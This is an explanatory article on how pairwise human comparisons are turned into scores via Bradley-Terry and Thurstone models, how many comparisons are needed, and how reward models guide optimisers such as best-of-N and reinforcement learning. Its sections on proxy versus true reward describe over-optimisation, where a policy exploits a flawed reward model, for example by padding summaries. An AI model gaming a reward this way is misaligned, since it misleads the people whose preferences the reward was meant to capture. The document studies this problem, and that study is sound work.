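# How many pairwise comparisons a preference model needs to guide an optimiser

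## Comparisons, learned scores and optimisers

Preference-based optimisation is a way to find good options when nobody can write a formula for what makes an option good. People compare options in pairs and say which is better. A statistical model turns their answers into a score, and a computer program searches for options that score highly. Designers can use this approach to adjust the colours of a photograph, and AI companies use it to train the language models behind chatbots. Each comparison takes someone's time, so whoever runs the process has to decide how many to collect. That depends on how hard the program will search, because the score is only an estimate. If the score is inaccurate, a thorough search may find options whose scores are too high, even where a light search may still have found a decent one.

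### From a comparison to a chosen option

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that the AI company OpenAI built to summarise long internet forum posts in a sentence or two. A language model can write any number of summaries of a post, but their quality varies widely, and the hard part is getting a good one.

The process starts when a hired reader is given a post and two summaries of it, and picks the better summary. Each choice is one comparison, and the readers together make tens of thousands.

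Next, the researchers modify a copy of a language model to return a single number for a post and its summary. They adjust the model's parameters until the summary that the reader picked usually gets the higher number. A preference model, most often the Bradley-Terry model or the closely related Thurstone model, links the gap between two numbers to the probability of a choice. The trained neural network is called a *reward model*, and it can score any option, including options that nobody has compared.

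An optimiser then uses the score to choose an option. In the simplest version, a language model writes 100 summaries of a new post, the reward model scores them all, and the program returns the one with the highest score. No person has read that summary or compared it with another.

The reward model supplies scores because optimisers need far more judgments than people can give. Picking the best of 100 summaries for each of 10,000 posts takes a million scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had the same problem when they trained simulated robots and game-playing programs using human comparisons of short video clips. Their programs needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and paying a person to rate all of it would have cost too much.

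A program can also collect comparisons while it searches for an option. In photo editing, the options are settings of a dozen or so colour sliders, and the only judge is the person who wants the picture. Koyama, Sato and Goto (2020), in *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization*, review methods in which the program shows the user the best version so far beside a new one that its model rates as worth trying. The user picks one, and the program refits the model before choosing the next version to show. Nobody will make 10,000 judgments about one photograph, so the program has to choose the comparisons carefully.

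### Why people compare and do not give marks

Users asked to mark an option out of 100 need something to measure it against. Koyama and colleagues argue that users can give a reliable mark only when they know the range of possible designs, which they usually do not at the start of a job. A reader who gives 80 to the first summary may later find that most of the others are better, but the 80 stays in the data. Marks also drift as the reader's scale shifts, and early examples can anchor all the later ones. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) point out in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that some people mark generously and others cautiously. A comparison avoids much of this because the same reader judges both options at the same moment. Someone whose marks all run ten points high will still put the same summary first.

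Comparing items is usually quicker than scoring them, according to Shah and colleagues. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier to get consistent comparisons from people than consistent scores. They also wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it. For example, most people can tell which of two poems is better even if they couldn't have written either.

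A comparison with two possible answers carries at most one bit of information, whereas a mark on a 100-step scale can carry up to 6.6. But a direct comparison can be more accurate than one reconstructed from marks, because people do not compare two things by marking each in their heads and subtracting. Shah and colleagues use this point to reject the argument that marks must always be better because they show which item is higher and also by how much. Whether the gain in accuracy makes up for the lost detail depends on the task, and for some tasks marks remain the better choice.

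Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* that a person may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because A would have to score higher than itself, so one of the answers is usually treated as noise. Ou, Mayer and colleagues recommend letting people rank several options at once. Pairwise comparisons are still common, though, and the statistical methods for them are the best developed.

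### Proxy reward and true reward

The reward model gives each option a number, its *proxy reward*, and the optimiser uses only this number. The proxy reward stands in for the *true reward*, which is the score the option would get if people's preferences could be measured without error. "True" here means only true to those preferences, so if readers prefer a fluent summary with a factual error to an accurate one, the fluent summary has the higher true reward. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a short introduction to the mathematics of the subject, acknowledges that preferences can miss what matters and sets the problem aside.

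The two rewards could diverge over length, for example. Suppose the readers mostly chose the longer of two summaries because it usually covered more of the post. The training procedure has no direct access to their reasons, so the reward model may learn to score length itself. This does little harm among ordinary summaries, where the longer ones usually do cover more, but a summary padded with repetition gets a high proxy reward and a low true one.

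Experimenters cannot observe the true reward directly. They can estimate it by collecting new comparisons from people, which is expensive, or they can simulate the people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, simulated them. They used one large, fixed reward model, the *gold reward model*, to make all the comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on the results. The gold model's score counts as the true reward by definition, so the experimenter can compute it for any option. Such an experiment cannot capture things that real people do and a gold reward model does not, such as changing their minds.

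### Measuring how far an optimiser has gone

To say when an optimiser has gone too far, one needs a measure of how far it has gone. A *policy* is a system that produces options, such as the language model that writes the summaries. The *reference policy* is the policy before any optimisation. Optimising changes how often each possible summary comes out, and the usual measure of the change is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. Write π(y) for the probability that the optimised policy produces summary y of a given post, and π_ref(y) for the same probability under the reference policy. Then

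KL = average of log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

where the average runs over summaries drawn from the optimised policy. The logarithm is the natural one, and the unit is the nat. If the two policies are identical, the divergence is zero.

To see how large a nat is, suppose the optimised policy samples from the reference policy until it gets a summary in some favoured set, and that each sample has probability p of being in the set. Every summary in the set is then 1/p times as likely as before, so the divergence is log(1/p). If one in a hundred of the reference policy's samples is in the set, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

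*Best-of-N* is the method from the summary example: draw N options from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. It resembles taking the top 1/N of the distribution, but it is slightly less selective, because the best of N draws sometimes falls short of the top 1/N. The exact cost takes a few lines to work out. Give each summary a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference policy's output that scores no higher. A single draw has a rank spread evenly over that interval. The best of N draws has a rank below t only if all N draws do, which happens with probability t^N, so a summary of rank u becomes N·u^(N−1) times as likely as it was. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that factor, log N + (N−1)·(average of log u). Under best-of-N the average of log u is −1/N, which gives

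KL = log N − (N−1)/N.

For N = 10 this comes to 1.40 nats, for N = 100 to 3.62, and for N = 1,000 to 5.91.

The formula is an upper bound, although researchers treated it as exact for years. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, along with the result that the bound is close to the real value when the policy is unlikely to produce the same option twice among the N draws. This is usually the case for long texts. But if a policy has only two equally likely outputs, best-of-N can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large N becomes.

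Each tenfold increase in N adds only about 2.3 nats. Reaching 10 nats would take around 60,000 draws for every post, as OpenAI notes, so anyone who wants to optimise harder generally turns to reinforcement learning against a reward model. In this method, the policy repeatedly writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Most versions subtract from the score a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the reference policy, which helps keep the responses close to the kind that people compared.

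KL divergence works well for comparing amounts of optimisation within one method but poorly between methods, so a nat of best-of-N is not the same amount of optimisation as a nat of reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues explain that some changes to a policy raise the divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding very few nats.

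### Plateau and over-optimisation

As N increases in the summary example, the average proxy reward cannot fall, because the highest of eleven scores is never lower than the highest of the first ten. The true reward normally rises too at first, since the reward model has learned something real about what readers like.

After that the true reward may stop rising, however large N becomes. This is a *plateau*, and further optimisation wastes computing time but does no damage. Or the true reward may fall while the proxy reward keeps rising, which is *over-optimisation*. Experimenters have measured such declines in language models. Writers do not always distinguish the two outcomes, but *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines over-optimisation strictly, as the regime in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true one. The strict definition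 is the useful one because only over-optimisation makes it necessary to know where to stop. The proxy reward does not show that point, since it rises in both cases.

Over-optimisation is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. In *Lecture 9* of a course on training language models with human feedback, Lambert distinguishes the two by their results on held-out data. Overfitting makes those results worse, whereas over-optimisation improves the proxy reward even on held-out posts, but that reward no longer measures what people want.

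### Three meanings of "enough comparisons"

Statisticians, machine-learning researchers and interface designers disagree by orders of magnitude about how many comparisons are enough. Much of the disagreement arises because they need the comparisons for different purposes. Aouad and colleagues make similar distinctions when they compare their own question with earlier work.

**Ranking known options** takes enough comparisons to make the estimated order, or the estimated winner, very probably right. For example, twenty systems have each written one summary of a post, and somebody wants to find the best or rank all twenty. There are 190 possible pairs, and each summary can appear in as many comparisons as the budget allows. No search follows, because the best summary is already among the twenty.

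Predicting new choices requires enough comparisons for the reward model to score summaries that nobody has compared. The usual test is to set some comparisons aside during training and count how often the reward model gives the higher score to the summary that the reader chose. Guessing scores 50%, and even an excellent model scores well below 100% because readers disagree. The test pairs normally come from the same source as the training pairs, so the result shows how the model does on typical options.

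**Enough to optimise against.** The relevant measure is now the true reward of the one option that the optimiser returns, which is not typical because the optimiser picked it for its score. Suppose that one in every thousand summaries from the reference policy has some oddity that earns it a top score although readers would dislike it. A random test pair contains such a summary about 0.2% of the time, so the flaw lowers the measured accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, which hardly anyone would notice. Best-of-10 samples include one about 1% of the time, and best-of-1,000 samples include one 63% of the time. Whenever one is included, the optimiser returns a summary that readers dislike. The same reward model is therefore good enough for best-of-10 but not for best-of-1,000, which is why Aouad and colleagues ask how large a KL divergence a given number of comparisons can support. Conversely,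 a reward model that ranks the bad summaries in the wrong order will do poorly on a prediction test, but this doesn't affect the optimiser's result as long as the good summaries still score highest.

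## How the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models turn choices into scores

Suppose ten readers compare summary A with summary B, and seven prefer A. To turn that count into scores, a preference model assumes that each option has a *latent score*, a number nobody observes, and calculates the probability of each answer from the two options' scores. A fitting procedure then finds the scores that best explain the answers.

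If every reader always chose the better summary, comparisons would show the order of the summaries but not the distances between them. Because readers disagree, a 95% preference can indicate a larger gap than a 70% preference.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Louis Thurstone set out a model of this kind in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), with examples that included lifted weights, shades of grey and samples of handwriting. People who compare the same two samples repeatedly don't always give the same answer, so Thurstone reasoned that the impression a sample makes must fluctuate. He defined his scale so that each sample's impressions follow a normal distribution, with the sample's score S as its mean and σ as its standard deviation. In each comparison, the judge picks the sample that makes the better impression on that occasion.

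The difference between two Gaussian impressions is also Gaussian, and the judge picks A whenever it is positive. Let x be the number of standard deviations that matches the share of choices for A: 0 for 50%, 0.52 for 70%, 1.64 for 95%. The law is then

S_A − S_B = x · √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2r·σ_A·σ_B),

where r is the correlation between the two impressions. A judge in a generous mood thinks better of both samples, which makes r positive. If one fine sample makes its neighbour look worse, r is negative.

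In this form the law has more unknowns than equations, since every pair could have its own r. Thurstone listed five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. The simplest, Case V, takes the impressions to be uncorrelated and equally variable. With the shared σ as the unit of measurement, the law becomes

S_A − S_B = √2 · x.

A 70% preference means a score gap of about 0.74. Later writers usually mean Case V by "the Thurstone model", although Thurstone recommended it only for rough measurement and warned against assuming equal variability without testing it.

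A group of people can replace one person who judges repeatedly. Thurstone applied Case V to a group in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*. Using a group requires assuming that impressions are also normally distributed across its members, which he thought was safe unless prejudice split the group.

### The Bradley-Terry model and Luce's axiom

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry began with a ratio in 1952. Each option has a positive strength π, and

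P(A preferred to B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B).

In the Bradley-Terry model, an option three times as strong as its rival wins three times out of four. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with proposing it first, in 1929, to rate chess players. Zermelo's example was a New York tournament, according to *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*.

Taking logarithms turns the strengths into scores on an ordinary scale. With s = log π, the formula becomes the logistic function of the score gap:

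P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance that a reader prefers A, and gaps of 1, 2 and 3 give 73%, 88% and 95%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that the reader prefers A.

The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula in 1959 from what is now called Luce's choice axiom. It holds that the relative chances of choosing two options do not depend on the other options available. If a reader who sees twenty summaries is twice as likely to choose A as B, the reader should still be twice as likely to choose A when shown only those two. If π is each option's probability of being chosen from the full set, the axiom implies that the probability of choosing A from any smaller set that includes it is π_A divided by the sum of the π's in that set. For a set of two, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

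The axiom is less plausible when options are near-duplicates. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to take a car or a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The axiom gives each vehicle a third of the trips, but we would expect the car to keep its half and the buses to share the rest. Fang, Han and colleagues note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) that people keep using the axiom despite such paradoxes because it makes the mathematics tractable.

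### Deriving both models from a score plus noise

In Thurstone's account of fluctuating impressions, an option's perceived value is its score plus random noise, and the reader picks the option with the higher perceived value. Case V assumes independent Gaussian noise, here with a standard deviation of 1 for each option. The difference between the two perceived values then has a standard deviation of √2, so the probability of preferring A to B is Φ((s_A − s_B)/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The Bradley-Terry model also follows from this account if the noise has a different shape.

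Now let the noise follow a *Gumbel distribution*, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The probability that an option with score s has a perceived value below x is exp(−π·e^−x), where π = e^s. A wins if B's perceived value is below A's, so one takes the probability of that event for each value x that A might have, and averages:

P(A preferred to B) = ∫ exp(−π_B·e^−x) · π_A·e^−x · exp(−π_A·e^−x) dx.

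Substituting u = e^−x leaves π_A times the integral of exp(−(π_A + π_B)·u) from zero to infinity. That integral equals 1/(π_A + π_B), so the result is π_A/(π_A + π_B).

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, describe a psychological reason for each shape. An impression that arises from many small stimuli is roughly Gaussian if the mind averages them, and Gumbel, for many common kinds of stimulus, if the strongest one decides. But pairwise choices cannot show that the noise is Gumbel, because other noise distributions produce exactly the same logistic curve for pairs, as Yellott (1977) proved in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*. Only the Gumbel also agrees with Luce's axiom when people choose among three options.

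### Fitting scores to the answers

Let w_ij be the number of times readers preferred option i to option j, and let p_ij be the probability that the model gives to that answer. If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole data set is the product of the probabilities of the single answers. Its logarithm is the *log-likelihood*:

log L = sum over i and j of w_ij · log p_ij.

Maximum likelihood fitting chooses the scores that maximise this sum. In the best Bradley-Terry fit, each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number. The fitting program can start with any scores, raise those of options that have won more often than expected, lower the others, and repeat. Reward models use the same log-likelihood, with a neural network computing the scores.

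Bradley analyses a taste test of four versions of a food product, with 372 comparisons in all. The scores below are the logarithms of his fitted strengths, with version 1's score set to zero.

| Version | Comparisons | Wins | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 251 | 66 | 0 |
| 2 | 261 | 205 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 117 | 56 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 115 | 45 | 0.28 |

Although nobody compared version 3 with version 4, the fitted scores imply that 62% of tasters would prefer version 3, because it did better against versions 1 and 2. Bradley also checked whether giving each pair its own probability would explain the answers noticeably better than the four scores did, and found no evidence that it would.

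This use of indirect evidence reduces the number of comparisons needed. Without a model, each of the 190 pairs among twenty summaries would have its own unknown probability. The Bradley-Terry model has only 19 unknowns, the gaps between consecutive scores, so each answer helps to estimate many pairs.

### When the fit is not unique or does not exist

The choice probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves them unchanged. The data therefore determine the scores only up to an added constant, which analysts usually fix by setting one score, or the sum of the scores, to zero. This does not affect an optimiser choosing from the list, because the same option still has the highest score. The noise in readers' choices sets the unit of the scale, so if readers became more erratic, the fitted gaps would shrink even though the summaries had not changed.

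A more serious failure occurs when the comparison graph, which links options that people have compared, splits into disconnected parts. Suppose readers compare ten summaries with one another and another ten with one another, but never compare summaries across the two groups. Adding the same amount, however large, to every score in the first group would not change the probability of any answer the readers gave, so the data can't show which group is better.

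The fit also fails if one option never loses. Raising its score always makes its wins more probable, so the likelihood keeps growing and no finite score is best. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, gives a condition due to the mathematician Lester Ford that rules out both failures: however one divides the options into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. When this condition fails, some fitted probabilities may still be usable. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, show how to trace chains of wins through the graph to find which probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, which are exactly 0 or 1, and which the data do not determine.

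Small data sets often have this problem. An option that 80% of readers prefer to its only rival has an 11% chance of winning all of ten comparisons. An option that has won its only comparison also gets an infinite score, and an optimiser that used the fitted scores without adjustment would choose it. Analysts commonly prevent this by subtracting a penalty for large scores from the log-likelihood. For a fixed list of options, the problem disappears as answers accumulate. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) gives the standard result that the fitted scores approach the real ones if the graph is connected and the number of comparisons on every linked pair keeps growing.

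### What one comparison reveals

With seven wins in ten, the estimated gap between A and B is log(7/3), or 0.85. Its *standard error*, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, depends on two things. The share of wins has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n) after n comparisons, where p is the probability of preferring A. The slope of the logistic curve converts an error in the share into an error in the gap, and that slope is p(1−p). Dividing gives

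standard error of the gap = 1 / √(n·p(1−p)).

For p = 0.7 and n = 10, the standard error is 0.69. The interval of two standard errors either side of the estimate runs from −0.53 to 2.23, which corresponds to a preference for A of between 37% and 90%. The order of the two summaries is therefore uncertain. If readers had no preference, one summary or the other would still win at least seven of ten comparisons about a third of the time.

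Closer pairs need far more comparisons. Suppose the real preference is 55%, 5 percentage points from a coin toss. The standard error of a share near one half is 0.5/√n, so two standard errors equal 0.05 when n is 400. Even with 400 comparisons, the test detects the preference only about half the time, because the observed share is as likely to fall below 55% as above it. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 800 comparisons. With a 51% preference, it takes 10,000 comparisons for two standard errors to equal the 1-point gap. An optimiser is likely to meet such close pairs late in a search, once it has discarded the plainly worse options.

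The quantity p(1−p) is also the information that one comparison gives about the score gap. It is largest when both items are equally likely to be chosen and falls towards zero as one becomes almost certain to be chosen.

| Preference for A | Score gap | p(1−p) | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.19 | 133 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.09 | 278 |
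| 99% | 4.60 | 0.01 | 2,525 |

When the expected share of wins is 50%, widening the gap between two scores by 0.1 changes that share by 2.5 percentage points. At 99%, the same change moves the share by only 0.1 points, and detecting that takes thousands of answers. Thurstone had already pointed out that observed shares of 0.99 and 0.55 are not equally reliable and should not have equal weight in a fit.

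The 400 comparisons for a 55% preference are needed to find the order of the two options, which is a different task from measuring the gap between them. In a 99% pair, a handful of answers will usually show which option is ahead, but not how far ahead. In a 55% pair, 400 answers measure the gap to within about 0.1, but the gap is only 0.2. Comparing a promising summary with a close rival therefore does much more to pin down its score than comparing it with a poor one.

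### What the models assume

These calculations hold only if the model is right. More comparisons shrink the standard error but do not correct a false assumption.

Both models put every option on one scale that all readers share. Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper includes an example where this fails. Two tasters compared pork from pigs on three diets, and each taster judged every pair five times. The first taster chose the diet 1 pork in one of ten comparisons, and the second chose it in seven of ten. Pooling their answers gives the three diets 8, 12 and 10 wins out of 20, and the resulting scores are close together and don't match either taster's preferences.

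Placing all options on one scale implies *stochastic transitivity*, a rule about preferences that hold more often than not. In its weak form, if most choices favour A over B and most favour B over C, then most must favour A over C. Fang and colleagues define the strong form, under which the probability of choosing A over C must be at least as large as the larger of the other two probabilities. If A is chosen over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, A must be chosen over C at least 80% of the time. Because score gaps add up, Bradley-Terry predicts exactly how often, giving 90% in this case, and Thurstone does the same, giving 91%. Probabilities that form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, refute the rule, but a single cycle in one person's answers does not, since a slip can produce it.

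The likelihood also treats the answers as *independent*, each drawn afresh with the probability that the scores imply. If ten answers come from one reader who dislikes long summaries, they give less information than ten answers from different people, and the formula above gives too small a standard error. Fang and colleagues also require that the choice of pairs not depend on how good the options are. A program that picks each new pair based on earlier answers breaks this requirement, so the usual standard errors may not apply.

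Finally, the noise must be the same for all options. Thurstone shows why in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*. Suppose impressions of sample B vary 1.5 times as much as impressions of A, and impressions of C vary 1.5 times as much as those of B. If B is 1 unit better than A, and C is 1.5 units better than B, then 71% of judgments favour the better sample in each pair. Case V would therefore assign the two pairs equal gaps, although the second gap is 1.5 times the first. Some readers' judgments can also be noisier than others', and adding careless readers to the data makes every gap look smaller.

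### How much the choice of curve matters

The logistic and normal curves have different units, so a fair comparison needs a common scale. In the table, one unit is the score gap at which a reader picks the better option 75% of the time under each model. The entries give the chance that a reader picks the worse option.

| Score gap | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36.6% | 36.8% |
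| 1 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 10.0% | 8.9% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 0.35% |
| 5 | 0.41% | 0.04% |

The two models' curves are almost the same up to a score gap of 2. Even at a gap of 2, telling them apart at two standard errors would take more than 2,500 comparisons of a pair whose gap was already known exactly. Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models are usually very similar in practice. Bradley preferred the logistic version mainly because statisticians had developed more extensions of it.

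In the tails, the curves differ by a factor of three at a gap of 4 and about ten at a gap of 5. If a reader clicks the wrong button on a very lopsided pair, the Thurstone model gives that answer a probability near zero, and fitting the model pulls the two scores together sharply. This pull grows with the gap, whereas under Bradley-Terry it never exceeds a fixed limit, so a few careless clicks can distort a Thurstone fit more.

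The choice of curve also affects the size of large gaps. A 99% preference corresponds to a gap of 4.2 units under Bradley-Terry and 3.4 under Thurstone. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so once the model is fitted, stretching the large gaps would not change which summary it returns. Reinforcement learning maximises the average score, so stretching the gaps may make it accept slightly worse summaries of many posts in exchange for very high scores on a few.

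## Comparisons needed to score or rank a fixed list

Measuring the score gap between two near-equal summaries to a standard error of 0.2 takes 100 comparisons. A list of 100 summaries contains 4,950 pairs, so measuring every gap separately would take 495,000 comparisons. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the comparisons together reaches the same accuracy with about 9,900, because each comparison also helps estimate the scores of summaries outside the pair.

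Finding only the best summary may take fewer comparisons, and so may choosing each pair based on earlier answers. Here, d is the number of items on the list and n is the total number of comparisons.

### A worked example with 100 summaries

Suppose a program draws pairs at random from d summaries of nearly equal quality and shows each pair to a reader. Every comparison involves two summaries, so each summary takes part in about 2n/d of them. The information in a near-even comparison, p(1−p), is 1/4. Because the opponents keep changing, the errors in their scores largely cancel, and the comparisons in effect measure each summary against the average of the list. The variance of its score is then about

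1 / (2n/d · 1/4) = 2d/n.

Variance is measured in squared *logits*, where a logit is one unit of the Bradley-Terry scale. A standard error of 0.2 logits corresponds to a variance of 0.04, which requires n = 5,000 comparisons when d = 100. Each summary then appears in about 100 comparisons, although most pairs are compared at most once.

Halving the standard error to 0.1 takes four times as many comparisons (20,000), and doubling the list to 200 summaries takes twice as many (10,000). Lopsided pairs carry less information, so if a typical pair splits the readers 75 to 25, the number of comparisons needed rises from 5,000 to roughly 6,700.

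Even 5,000 comparisons will not put the whole list in order. The gap between two scores has a standard error of 0.28, because both scores contribute error. The order of any two summaries whose scores differ by less than two standard errors (0.57, or a 64% preference) remains in doubt. In a list of near-equal summaries, that includes most pairs.

### Complete, star and chain designs

Pairs need not be chosen at random. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how the error grows for any set of pairs fixed in advance, under both the Bradley-Terry and the Thurstone models. They studied the *minimax* error, which is the smallest worst-case error, over all possible true scores, that any estimation method can achieve. Maximum likelihood comes within a constant factor of it.

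They measured the error in two ways. The *prediction error* is the average squared error in the score gap between the two items in a pair, with each pair weighted by how often the readers saw it. It grows in proportion to d/n for every connected comparison graph. The *score error* is the sum of the squared errors in all d scores, and it depends heavily on the graph.

The number of comparisons needed depends on the graph's *spectral gap*, λ. Each item is assigned a number, so that the numbers add up to zero and their squares add up to one. The difference between the two items' numbers in each comparison is squared, then averaged over all the comparisons. λ is the smallest average that any such assignment can produce. If the graph is split into two disconnected parts, every item in one part can have the same positive number and every item in the other the same negative number. Every compared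 pair then has a difference of zero, so λ is zero. If the graph has a bottleneck, λ is close to zero.

Shah and colleagues proved that the score error is at most of order d/(λn) and, for any graph, at least of order d²/n. Since λ cannot exceed 2/(d−1), the best graphs achieve an error of order d²/n. The average error per item is then of order d/n, which matches the growth in the worked example.

In a complete design, readers compare every pair equally often. In a star, they compare one central item with each of the others. In a chain, they compare the first item with the second, the second with the third, and so on. The last column of the table gives the number of comparisons needed to reach an average standard error of 0.2 for 100 near-equal items, calculated from the spectrum of each design's graph.

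| Design | Spectral gap | Score error | Comparisons for 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2/(d−1) | d²/n | 4,900 |
| Star | 1/(d−1) | d²/n | 9,700 |
| Chain | about π²/d³ | between d³/n and d⁴/n | 165,000 |

The chain does so badly because the variances of its links add up, like resistances in series. Each linked pair acts like a resistor whose resistance falls as readers compare the pair more often, and the variance of the estimated gap between any two items equals the resistance between them. With 5,000 comparisons, the estimated gap between the ends of a 100-item chain has a standard error of 2.8, ten times the figure for the complete design. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that the relative error in the estimated strengths grows with the square root of the graph's resistance, once every linked pair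 has had enough comparisons. No method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

The chain's prediction error is still as low as any other design's. The estimated gap between neighbours on the chain has a standard error of 0.28, the same as for pairs in the complete design. A test on fresh comparisons of neighbours would therefore reveal no problem, even though the scores give almost no information about distant pairs.

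The star is within a factor of two of the best design, but if the central item is much better than the rest, it wins nearly every comparison and the answers carry little information. It is safer to give each item a few randomly chosen opponents. Sparse graphs without bottlenecks, which mathematicians call *expanders*, also achieve the d²/n rate, with far fewer distinct pairs than the complete design. A team can create a bottleneck by accident if it judges two batches separately and joins them through a single pair. The bounds for that graph are the same as for the chain.

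Shah and colleagues also tested five designs with 140 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers compared areas of circles, ages of people in photographs and distances between cities. The complete design generally gave the smallest errors and the chain the largest, as the theory predicts.

### Why the score gaps need a limit

The d²/n rate assumes a known limit B on how far any score can lie from the average. Without that limit, the worst-case error is infinite however many comparisons the readers make.

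The proof is short. Whatever the scores, the better item has at least an even chance of winning each comparison, so there is at least a 1 in 2^n chance that the better item wins all n. If that happens, the answers would fit equally well if every gap were ten or a thousand times as large, so no method can tell these cases apart. This outcome is very unlikely, but the error it can cause has no upper limit, so the average error has no upper limit either. Subtracting a penalty for large scores avoids the problem only by assuming that very large gaps are rare.

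The limit also affects the constants. In 2014, Shah and colleagues published explicit constants for the Bradley-Terry prediction error, and their upper bound contains the factor (e^B + e^−B)⁴. Raising B from 1 to 2 logits multiplies this factor by 35. The true error probably grows much less, since the upper and lower bounds already differ by a factor of more than 100,000 at B = 1. The theorems show how the error scales with d and n, but they can't be used to set a budget. In the 2015 simulations, which used the Thurstone model, the multiplier in front of d²/n stayed below about 9. In the worked example, it is 2 for near-equal items under Bradley-Terry.

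### Marks scale in the same way

Readers can instead give items marks, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If n marks are spread evenly over d items, each item gets n/d marks and their average has variance σ²·d/n. The variance for comparisons depends on d and n in the same way, so the choice between formats depends on how noisy each kind of answer is and, in practice, how long it takes, rather than on the length of the list or the number of answers.

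Shah and colleagues tested direct comparisons against individual estimates or ratings in seven tasks on Mechanical Turk. When workers compared two circles directly, 6% of their answers were wrong. When workers estimated each circle's area and the researchers derived the order from the estimates, 17% were wrong, and the task took 181 seconds instead of 98. Direct comparison also gave fewer errors or disagreements in five other tasks, although sometimes by only two or three percentage points. For advertising taglines, workers disagreed slightly more often when comparing than when rating.

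The researchers then fitted scores to the answers of five workers at a time. For distances between cities, scores fitted to comparisons had about half the squared error of those fitted to marks. For counting spelling mistakes, where comparisons and marks were about equally noisy, the errors were about the same.

### Sorting with error-free answers

All of these designs choose all the pairs before anyone answers. *Active selection* chooses each pair based on the answers so far, and its advantage is easiest to see when the answers contain no errors.

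A program can build an ordered list by insertion. It compares each new summary with the middle one on the list, then with the middle one of the half where the new summary belongs, and so on until only one place is left. Any method needs at least log₂(d!) answers in the worst case, because d items have d! possible orders and each answer may rule out no more than half of those remaining. Twenty summaries form 190 pairs and need at least 62 answers. A thousand summaries form 499,500 pairs and need at least about 8,530 answers, while insertion needs at most 8,977.

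Fixing the pairs in advance loses nearly all of this saving. Two summaries that end up next to each other in the ranking must be compared directly, because no other comparison can show which is better, and nobody knows beforehand which pairs these will be. A random 99% of the pairs among 1,000 summaries would include all 999 neighbouring pairs only about once in 23,000 attempts.

### Items with known positions

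Sorting treats all d! orders as possible, but some of them may be implausible. Suppose summaries differ only in length and amount of detail, so each is a point on a two-dimensional map. A reader has an ideal point on the map and prefers whichever summary is closer to it. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, studied this for maps with any number of dimensions, k. The algorithm is given the items' positions but not the ideal point.

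The points equally far from two summaries form a line, and each answer shows which side of that line the ideal point is on. The lines for all the pairs cut the map into regions, and each region corresponds to one ranking. For d summaries on a k-dimensional map, the number of regions grows like d^(2k), far more slowly than d!, so the minimum number of answers is of order 2k·log₂ d. For 1,000 summaries on a two-dimensional map, that is just under 40.

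Jamieson and Nowak's method adds items to the ranking one at a time, in random order. The reader compares a pair only if its dividing line crosses the region where the ideal point could still be. Otherwise, the answer follows from the map. After m items the region is usually small, and the chance that a new line crosses it is of order k/m². There are m new lines to check, so the next item needs about k/m comparisons on average. Adding these up over the whole list gives a total of order k·log d. In simulations with 100 items and up to 100 dimensions, the method never needed more than twice the minimum number of comparisons.

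The average assumes that all rankings are equally likely, and the worst case is much worse. Even in two dimensions, some arrangements of items create a region with d−1 sides. If the ideal point is inside it, a program may have to ask d−1 questions, one for each side. Choosing pairs at random also takes many questions in the typical case. A program would have to ask about at least 71% of all pairs to have an even chance of determining a ranking on a two-dimensional map.

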